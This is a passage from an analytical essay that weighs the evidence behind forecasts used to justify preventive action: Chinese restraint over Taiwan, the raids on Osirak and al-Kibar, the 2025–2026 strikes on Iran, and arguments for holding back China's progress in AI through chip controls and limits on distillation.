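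Davidson's argument is reasonable because the 2026 assessment listed possible American intervention among the factors Beijing would weigh. But it leaves out the possibility that China was not going to attack by 2027 anyway. He could therefore cite a war as proof of his forecast or peace as proof that his advice had worked.

Soviet restraint in 1950 and 1951, before Western rearmament took effect, helped to test a similar claim. Chinese restraint is a weaker test because, if China would not be ready until 2027, it could be holding back before then only because its preparations are unfinished.

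The reasons for China's restraint are more useful evidence. The officials who spoke to Reuters mainly credited the purges and Taiwan's coming election, neither of which was an American preparation. Axios' *Taiwan 2027* (2025) reports that, according to former Pentagon official Ely Ratner, the airstrips, ports and bases the United States was building on Pacific islands were mostly in their early stages. Unfinished bases can't have done much to deter an attack, although the missiles in the Philippines and Japan's rearmament may have.

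Chinese records showing that leaders shelved an invasion because of those missiles, or because they expected Japan to fight, would strongly support Davidson's case. Records showing that they had never planned to attack before 2028 would weaken it. Such records may stay secret for decades, but changes in American support could provide some evidence sooner. Since May 2026 Trump has held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion. If China's forces become ready while American support weakens, and China still does not attack, deterrence will look less important in keeping the peace. If Chinese pressure rises soon after support falls, and Taiwan's election and the purges cannot explain the change, Davidson's case will look stronger.

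## Checking whether an attack would work: from Iraq in 1981 to Iran in 2026

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the best evidence on forecast 3, that acting now will stop the rival. Such an attack worked if the rival gets the bomb later than it would have without the attack. Photographs of wrecked buildings do not show this, partly because an attack can also change how badly the rival wants the bomb.

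Suppose a government has not decided to build a bomb, and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that it will. On average it will decide after ten years. If the work then takes a year, the government will have a bomb after 11. Suppose an attack destroys equipment and adds two years to the work. If the attack also raises the yearly chance of a decision to 20 per cent, the government will decide after five years on average and have a bomb after eight, three years sooner than without the attack. Even a rise from 10 to 12.5 per cent would cancel the two years gained. But if the government had already decided to build a bomb, an attack could not make it decide sooner, and the attacker would gain the full two years.

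### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that without the raid Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs".

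Osirak could have given Iraq plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a bomb. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates of how much the reactor could have produced. Even the most sophisticated design needs about 5 kg, so the estimates imply very different timetables for building a bomb.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
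|---|---|---|
| CIA | About 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | About 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | About 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | About 8 kg | 7.5 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical than any of them. It thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough material for one bomb, even if it evaded every inspection.

Iraq would have found it hard to evade the inspections. French technicians worked at the reactor and filed daily reports. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used so much fuel that France, the supplier, would have noticed and could have stopped deliveries. Roger Richter, a former International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) official, was less confident in the inspections. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for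 a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and concluded that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult technical method. Her study, as quoted by USC Dornsife, described the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized". Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist he had imprisoned in 1979, who went on to run the programme. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons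 work continued elsewhere.

On 17 August 1981, the State Department's intelligence branch judged that Israel's raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in a nuclear bomb, as The Independent reported in *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021).

However, scholars disagree about whether Saddam had already decided to build a bomb. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one, which is hard to reconcile with Braut-Hegghammer's finding. The evidence for that order comes from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist whom a former colleague and two former weapons inspectors accused of overstating his role or his experiences. If Hamza was right about the order, the raid did less to strengthen Saddam's motive, and the case for the raid is stronger.

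Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best, points out that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. He argues that losing the reactor made Iraq switch from plutonium to enriched uranium as the fuel for a bomb, and that it could not overcome the technical problems of enrichment. Israeli specialists had made a similar case during the crisis over Kuwait, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*. Reiter replies that Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid, because its scientists had not yet solved problems of bomb design that arise with either material.

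Jafar thought Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, 12 or 13 years after the raid. If the Israeli estimate of the reactor was right and inspections would have failed, the raid delayed the material for a bomb by roughly a decade. If the Congressional Research Service was right, the raid's effect was somewhere between delaying the material by about three years and hastening it by about 18. If inspections would have worked, as Reiter believes, Osirak would never have produced a bomb and the raid only gave Saddam a reason to start again in secret.

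Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence, thinks such calculations miss the point. In *The Begin Doctrine*, a 2018 essay published by the Israeli research institute INSS, he argues that the delay lasted far longer than any technical estimate suggested, because other events then diverted Iraq from the bomb. He is right that Iraq never got one, but the event that interrupted the programme was the Gulf War of 1991, which Saddam brought on by invading Kuwait. Bombing a reactor can gain time in which a rival might make a mistake that large, but an attacker can't plan on it.

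### Syria and the wider record

Syria offers better support for bombing. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, with North Korean help, at al-Kibar in the eastern desert. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to do it, but he feared "severe blowback" from bombing without warning. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and nobody has found evidence of a larger programme afterwards. Yadlin credits Israel's silence about the raid, which let President Bashar al-Assad pretend nothing had happened and avoid retaliating. In 2011 a civil war began, and the Islamic State later captured the area around the site.

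Syria depended on one reactor and one foreign supplier. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq in 1981 also had a single main chokepoint, but that an attacker would probably need to destroy at least half a dozen sites in Iran.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Its statistical analysis found that attacking or seriously considering it was more likely when the two states had already fought each other, when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. In 2020 another team reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past fighting, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

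Fuhrmann and Kreps reported in an earlier version of their paper that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. A government's willingness to attack is therefore good evidence that it is frightened, but not that the attack will succeed or that the consequences for the attacker will be mild.

The same two scholars examined what 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 had achieved. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks achieved less, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In 1943, for example, Allied bombers dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme and delayed production by a few months. In 1991 American aircraft missed many of their Iraqi nuclear targets and did not attack others because nobody had found them.

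Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks worked best when the threat was still far off, which is also when international law supports them least. Yadlin describes the attacker's side of this dilemma, in which a reactor may already be running, and too dangerous to bomb, by the time an attack on it seems legitimate. In the threshold calculation, e, the share of the risk an attack removes, therefore tends to be highest when the evidence for p, the probability of the threat, is weakest.

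In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how far the target's nuclear program has advanced. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that is partway there could give up or try harder. A state that can already make its own bomb fuel will lose less time and may try harder. In 2011 she gave Iran as her example of this last kind, writing that its elite seemed not to have agreed on building a bomb and that an attack could lead to one sooner.

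### Thirty years of forecasts about Iran

Iran's programme uses centrifuges to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to 3–5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. Officials have been predicting an Iranian bomb since before Iran could enrich any useful amount.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
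|---|---|---|---|
| January 1992 | Netanyahu, then a member of parliament | Iran could make a bomb unaided in three to five years | It had no working enrichment plant by 1997 |
| October 1992 | Shimon Peres, Israeli foreign minister | Iran will have a bomb by 1999 | No bomb |
| January 1995 | American and Israeli officials | Iran could have a bomb in about five years | No bomb, and still no enrichment plant |
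| November 2007 | US intelligence agencies | Iran could make enough uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015 | By 2013 it could have done so within months, but did not |
| September 2012 | Netanyahu, at the UN | By mid-2013 Iran could be months or weeks from enough uranium for a bomb | It kept its stock below the limit he had drawn |
| July 2024 | Antony Blinken, US secretary of state | Iran could make enough uranium for a bomb in one or two weeks | It did not |
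| June 2025 | Netanyahu | Iran could make a bomb within a year, perhaps within months | Israel attacked the same day |

Peres is the only one in the table who said that Iran would have a bomb, while the others described only what it could do. Their forecasts of capability were wrong in the 1990s and roughly right from 2007 on, but Iran still had no bomb. The later forecasts also cover only the uranium. Turning it into a weapon would take months more, and perhaps over a year for one that fits on a missile.

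Iran's leaders seem to have chosen to stay close to being able to build a nuclear bomb without building one. American agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified that Iran was not building a bomb and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme.

Advocates of action can say that the forecasts failed because people acted on them. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. Assassins killed several Iranian scientists. An agreement in 2015 lengthened the time Iran would need to make a bomb's worth of uranium from two or three months to about a year, until Trump withdrew from it in 2018. These measures may explain why Iran had no bomb by some of the later forecast dates.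 They don't explain why Peres's forecast for 1999 was wrong, because they all came after that year.

### The strikes of June 2025

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. According to Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?*, IAEA head Rafael Grossi had warned that this could in theory make as many as ten bombs if enriched further. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Israel attacked the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, and two days later the fighting stopped. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel, together about a hundred times the number killed at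 Osirak.

American officials gave very different accounts of what the strikes had achieved.

| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked preliminary report | 24 June | A delay of a few months |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | 25 June | Several key sites would take years to rebuild |
| Grossi, for the IAEA | Late June | Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months |
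| Pentagon spokesman | 2 July | A delay of one to two years |

These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because they do not all measure the same thing. Rebuilding Fordow and Natanz would take years, but Iran would not need plants of that size to make one bomb. Most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60 per cent, so if Iran could still reach its stockpile of that material, a small hidden centrifuge hall might be enough to enrich it to weapons grade. A government that fears one bomb should therefore ask how long the quickest remaining route would take, while one that fears a large arsenal has more reason to ask how long the plants would take to rebuild.

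Iran doesn't seem to have taken the quickest route. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that it had tried to repair or rebuild the nuclear sites damaged in either year, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The estimates of "months" were again about what Iran could do. But Grossi's inspectors had not been inside the bombed sites, and his finding does not rule out work elsewhere.

### The war of 2026

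Eight months after the first strikes, Israel and the United States attacked again, for the reasons Netanyahu gave at his press conference in March 2026. The opening strikes of the new war killed Khamenei. Less than a year earlier, American intelligence had reported that he had not authorised a bomb.

JNS's *The window of opportunity on Iran is getting narrower*, a November 2026 opinion article by an advocate of more fighting, gives one of the fuller lists of the war's results. The writer had strong reasons to make the war sound worthwhile and also to stress what it had not achieved.

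| Destroyed or damaged | What remains |
|---|---|
| The ability to enrich uranium and make centrifuges | Enriched uranium, presumably underground |
| Most large-scale missile production | Thousands of missiles and drones |
| Khamenei, top commanders and leading nuclear scientists | The regime, with the Revolutionary Guards now its strongest force |
| Most of the navy's ships | A Strait of Hormuz that has not fully reopened |
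| Some energy infrastructure | A fortified nuclear site called Pickaxe Mountain |

The losses on the left are large, but the uranium and the fortified site are most likely to matter for a first bomb. JNS concedes that all the gains are reversible.

The war has also hurt oil-importing countries that had no part in the dispute, because about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the fighting began. JNS describes Iran's economic crisis, under an American blockade and embargo, as the worst since the 1979 revolution. The article also argues that economic pressure alone is unlikely to bring down the government, which rules by force and can save what money there is for its supporters. If so, ordinary Iranians are suffering most of the harm from a policy meant to weaken their rulers.

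The war also left outsiders knowing less about the programme. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed an interim deal that was supposed to let inspectors back into the enrichment sites (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). Grossi said the inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews, 2026, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*). In July he still believed the uranium was at the nuclear sites, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026, *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*).

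By November the inspections had not happened. Grossi said the IAEA could not tell where Iran's nuclear material was or what had become of it, according to *غروسي*, an Arabic report in Asharq Al-Awsat. His inspectors had been unable to track the enriched uranium continuously for about 18 months and could visit only the power station at Bushehr. The United States was offering $20 million for information about the programme. Gulf News reported that the IAEA did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether it held any nuclear material.

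Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested that the IAEA probably wanted to see how well American weapons had worked. That suspicion may be an excuse to hide something, but a state that expects more bombing also has a genuine reason not to reveal which parts of a site survived.

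### The window in November 2026

In *השעון מתקתק* ("The clock is ticking", 19 November 2026), the Israeli journalist Yossi Yehoshua reported that Iran was quickly rebuilding its nuclear and missile capabilities and moving production underground, and that Israeli officials worried that they were losing their chance to strike. His account is hard to reconcile with Grossi's unless the nuclear work was going on away from the bombed sites.

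Yehoshua writes that bombing Iran again would not topple the regime, but might gain time, delay the rebuilding of the missile force and bring Iran back to negotiations in a weaker position. He adds that nobody can guarantee these gains. According to ynet, which published his article, army chief Eyal Zamir opposed going to war, while Roman Gofman, Netanyahu's choice to head the Mossad, pushed for it.

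The JNS article gives a different deadline. It urges Trump to act before January 2027, when it expects a new Congress to restrain him, and argues that he will then lack the political freedom for a large campaign. This window is closing because American voters elected a Congress that is less willing to fight, not because Iran is growing stronger. The article itself says that a long war without a clear victory has reduced Republican support for Israel. A government can have good reasons to act before it loses the votes in Congress, but losing them is not evidence that the threat is more probable or that an attack would work better now.

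In October, experts who spoke to Asharq Al-Awsat for *Iran's Postponed War* (2026) thought that war was drawing closer but that the elections were unlikely to change American or Israeli calculations.

There were also arguments for waiting. Since August, Trump had relied on economic pressure, hoping Iran's government would run out of money and collapse. Grossi called a return to negotiations essential and wanted inspectors to go back step by step, without waiting for a full political settlement.

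Qatar was trying to arrange such a settlement. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *A new strike on Iran?*, writes that Iran had demanded an end to the war, the blockade and the sanctions before it would discuss nuclear limits. Qatar proposed instead that the United States respond to each Iranian step, on the nuclear programme or on reopening the strait, with a step of its own, such as easing sanctions or releasing frozen money. China, perhaps with Russia, would guarantee the deal. Exchanging steps this way is a practical answer to a commitment problem, because neither side would have to give up much before seeing whether the other kept its word. The deal might still fail, as June's interim deal did on inspections.

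### Can repeated strikes contain Iran?

People who favour repeated strikes can argue that no single attack has to solve the problem, because Israel or the United States can bomb again each time Iran rebuilds and so keep it from ever getting a weapon. The record since June 2025 is consistent with this. Gulf News found no verified evidence that Iran had moved towards a bomb while inspectors were away. Israel has also shown that it can find and kill Iranian commanders and scientists, so Iranian leaders would have to expect that Israel might discover work on a bomb before it was finished.

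But Iran had no bomb before the strikes either, and American intelligence did not think it was building one. Its restraint since then may be partly due to the bombing, or it may be the same policy as before. Explaining why Iran has no bomb requires the same caution as explaining why the Soviet Union did not attack in 1954.

The harms and risks of an attack also accumulate if it has to be repeated, so a leader who counts only those of a single strike leaves out most of the total. Holding Iran back for ten years would take 15 campaigns if each gained eight months, the time between the starts of the first two, or five if each gained two years. If every campaign carried a 3 per cent chance of setting off a much larger disaster, the total risk would be 37 per cent for 15 campaigns and 14 per cent for five.

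Braut-Hegghammer doubted in 2011 that repeated strikes would be a lasting solution, and argued that they needed to be combined with some way of addressing the target's fears. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* applies a similar idea to Iran. The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this idea the preventive war paradox, meaning that a strike can succeed militarily and still leave the attacker less safe in the long run.

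There are some signs that Iran's motive has grown stronger. In November Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior official and adviser to the supreme leader, said Iran might enrich uranium to 90 per cent for propulsion systems, though this was not an official decision. Other Iranians want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Revolutionary Guards have gained influence, and two attacks in nine months have given them a strong argument that being close to a bomb does not protect Iran. In the example at the start of this section, a rise of only 2.5 percentage points in the yearly chance of a decision cancelled a two-year delay. Nobody can measure Iranian motives that precisely, so even a good estimate of the physical damage leaves the net delay uncertain.

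The loss of inspections makes each new deadline harder to judge. Before June 2025 the IAEA could report Iran's stock of its most highly enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. Now governments have to give more weight to rumours of tunnels. In the earlier model of secret arming, cutting the chance of detecting a real programme from 50 to 20 per cent raised the chance of a mistaken war from zero to 43 per cent. Similar uncertainty preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme. Bombing may therefore help to create uncertainty that makes further bombing look necessary.

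The deadlines so far fit this pattern. Eight months after claiming a lasting victory, Netanyahu was warning of a closing window, and by November 2026 Israeli officials again feared that a window was closing. The strikes may not have caused these deadlines, because a determined Iran would have dug deeper anyway. But however much time the strikes gained, the uranium is still unaccounted for, despite the interim deal and the blockade.

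If inspectors found all 440.9 kg of enriched uranium still buried where it was in June 2025, that would be good evidence that the strikes had kept Iran from using it, or that Iran had not tried. If some had gone to a new enrichment plant after the attacks, the case for containment would look much weaker. Inspectors would need to look beyond the bombed sites to find out. After 1981, they kept visiting Osirak while Iraq built its programme elsewhere.

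## Testing the forecasts behind calls to stop a rival's lead in AI

Unlike the warnings about Iran, which concerned a weapon that other countries had already built, calls for the United States to stop China from catching up in artificial intelligence rest on forecasts about the effects of something nobody has built yet. AI companies already use their own systems to help with research. If those systems could do most of the research, the leading country could use them to build better ones, which would speed up its research again. A lead of a few months might then grow to many years. The leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. On this view, a country that doesn't want to come second has to act before the acceleration begins.

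Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of the argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His example of a decisive lead was the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could be as decisive. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of "mere months" might be enough. He expected the leader to be able to find a rival's submarines, sabotage its nuclear forces with tiny drones and shoot down any remaining missiles.

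Aschenbrenner's remedies were much milder than his forecast. He wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets so that China could not steal them, and democratic allies to keep a "healthy lead". The allies could use part of that lead for safety, for instance by pausing for six months at a dangerous moment, and the rest to get other countries to accept limits on the technology.

The American AI company Anthropic made a more cautious version of the argument in May 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that democracies have "only a limited period of time" to set the terms of the competition, and that it may be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company supports three kinds of measure:

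- closing gaps in the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, including smuggling and Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres
- stopping Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers
- promoting American AI abroad

The first two measures are economic denial, and none involves force or sabotage. Anthropic also expects a continuing contest, not a race with a finish line, so its case does not depend on either side gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would hold back, which is a reason to check its evidence, just as Admiral Davidson's budget request was a reason to check his.

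### When AGI might arrive

A lead today matters most if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, arrives before the lead disappears. Serious forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different things. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed forecasts and possible limits on computing power, data and algorithms. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave much later dates.

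| Forecast | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024, as Lawfare summarised him | AI that does complex knowledge work at least as well as people | As soon as 2027 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | "Transformative" AI, like a country of geniuses in a data centre | By 2028 |
| Negele and colleagues, December 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work | Plausibly 2030–2040, or earlier |
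| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 |

The survey's dates for a machine that could do every task and for machines that could do every job are 69 years apart, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The wording of a question can evidently change the answer more than any recent discovery in AI has. The survey also assumed that nothing would seriously disrupt scientific work. Anthropic gave no probability for its date.

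Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. More recently, progress has often come sooner than people expected. Forecasters recruited in 2021 by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, predicted that the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems would be about 13 per cent by mid-2022, but it was 50 per cent. When the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, leading models scored in the low single digits. About a year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent on it in American government tests.

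AI systems' test results are still a poor guide to how well they can do a job. Negele and colleagues note that AI systems could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but Anthropic's Claude could not reliably run a small vending machine business. They also quote Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who said in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. Her forecast is hard to score because "approach" is vague, as is Davidson's "manifest".

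The date Aschenbrenner forecast has not passed, but some of his other forecasts can already be checked. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. This is a problem for the larger argument, which depends on how governments would behave if one pulled ahead.

When AGI arrives also affects which measures make sense. If it arrives in 2028, China will have little time to replace the chips it can't buy. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. If AGI arrives in 2040, China will have had 14 years to build up its own industry, and the chip restrictions will have given it a reason to hurry. Advocates who cite the short forecasts to show that the restrictions are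 urgent can't also assume that the effects will last if the long forecasts are right.

### How far behind China is

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers models that anyone can download and run. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a more recent estimate for China as a whole.

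| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own figures, April 2026 | The same model, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, on hacking tasks only | 4–7 months |
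| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months on average |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6–7 months |

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the test results, then finds when American models first reached a similar ability to DeepSeek's. The closest match was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

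The choice of tests explains most of the difference between CAISI's estimate of eight months and DeepSeek's estimate of two. On a well-known set of public science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. A test can't show how far apart two models are when both score close to full marks. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its figure more credible.

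A gap measured in percentages can give a different impression from one measured in months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart. The gap could still be several months, because a percentage does not show how long the follower will need to catch up.

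A single release can also quickly change people's view of the race. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one ranking of website coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the model had "reset the AI race". A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that in a simulated attack on a company's network Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, on 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so about 20 times. The evaluators called these results preliminary, but they make it hard to believe that the lead had vanished. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) was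 reporting that the lead might grow to nine months.

Even when analysts agree on which tests to use, they can measure "months behind" in different ways. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model usually falls between two American ones in capability. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can count from the American model just above it, from the one just below it, or from a smooth trend line. Epoch's figures for open and closed models show how much the choice of method can matter. Epoch puts the gap at four months, or eight points on its index. But the best models have gained 14 points a year, so eight points is about seven months of progress. Epoch also compares the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart.

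Open models are also an imperfect proxy for China's AI capabilities. The leading ones are mostly Chinese, but Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models to themselves. AISI warns against using its hacking tests to draw conclusions about other capabilities. No outside test covers the models that companies use internally. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models, only to selected partners in April 2026. If AI begins to speed up AI research, the most important gap may be between models that neither government's testers have seen.

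It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and got no clear answer. If a bigger lead is always better, no measurement can show that the danger has passed, and a government will always have a reason to add restrictions.

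### Whether a lead would grow

A simple model shows how much faster AI would have to make research for the argument to work. In the model, two countries do AI research at the same speed, and one is seven months ahead. Once a country reaches a certain level, its AI makes its research k times as fast. The leader works at the higher speed for seven months before the follower reaches that level, so by then it is ahead by 7k months of work at the old speed.

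If AI doubles the speed of research, a seven-month lead becomes 14 months' work, and if it makes research ten times as fast, the lead becomes almost six years' work. Research would have to go about 34 to 51 times as fast to match the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. With a head start of 24 months, 10 to 15 times would be enough, which is why people who expect an acceleration care so much about extending the lead first. In the model, the gap stops growing once the follower gets the same speedup, but it would keep growing if the leader kept reaching levels at which research sped up again.

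Any work that AI can't speed up limits k. If AI did 80 per cent of the work 20 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about four times as fast. It could go 34 times as fast only if less than 3 per cent of the work still took as long as it does now. Large experiments need scarce chips, so some of the work may be hard to speed up however capable the AI is.

AI companies can point to speed-ups on particular tasks. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox web browser used Mythos Preview to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. But finding bugs suits AI unusually well, because a programmer can check each one. Anthropic also argues that a lead in computing power compounds, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and discover better methods. This advantage should grow as AI takes over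 more of the research.

The overall figures do not show this yet. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, came out. Models without this ability improved by only six points a year, so the new method made a large difference. But if progress had then kept doubling, the line would have curved upwards. Companies were also using rapidly growing amounts of computing power, which suggests that advances were becoming harder to find about as fast as the help from AI was increasing.

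A steady rise of fourteen points a year on an index does not necessarily mean that AI's usefulness is rising steadily, and an acceleration that had just begun would still look like a straight line. The trend is evidence against the claim that a runaway acceleration was under way by 2026, but much weaker evidence against one in 2028.

The US lead over China is another test of these forecasts. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but its models are only about six and a half months ahead. That lead has not widened steadily since 2023, though it should have if an advantage in chips compounded quickly.

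Anthropic's answer is that Chinese companies have kept up by smuggling chips and copying American models. ChinaTalk says they benefit from distillation, published ideas and methods that American companies have already shown to work, much as a cyclist benefits from riding in the leader's slipstream. It estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. So Chinese companies may be closing a gap that would otherwise have grown. They might gain less this way if American companies stopped releasing their best models, since there would be less to copy. But they might gain much more if AI did most of the research, because a spy who stole one model would have stolen the equivalent of a whole research staff. This is why Aschenbrenner wanted better security before anything else.

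### From better AI to national power

A country can have the best AI without being the strongest, and the connection between the two has been studied less than AI itself, as CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) notes in introducing a report on AGI and US–China competition. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their economies, rather than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States did more to spread machine tools across its factories and train ordinary engineers to use them. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry, but the United States made wider use of computers, and Kahn's forecast that Japan would catch up proved wrong.

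If Ding is right, a seven-month lead in the best model matters much less than how quickly firms and armed forces learn to use one. He has argued elsewhere that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, which should reassure Americans who judge China by its best laboratories. Anthropic partly agrees that adoption matters, but fears that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

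For the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security officials and experts, who often called AI adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared armed forces that cannot absorb AI to someone offered a feast with his jaw wired shut. None of the interviewees was confident of predicting how AI would change international security.

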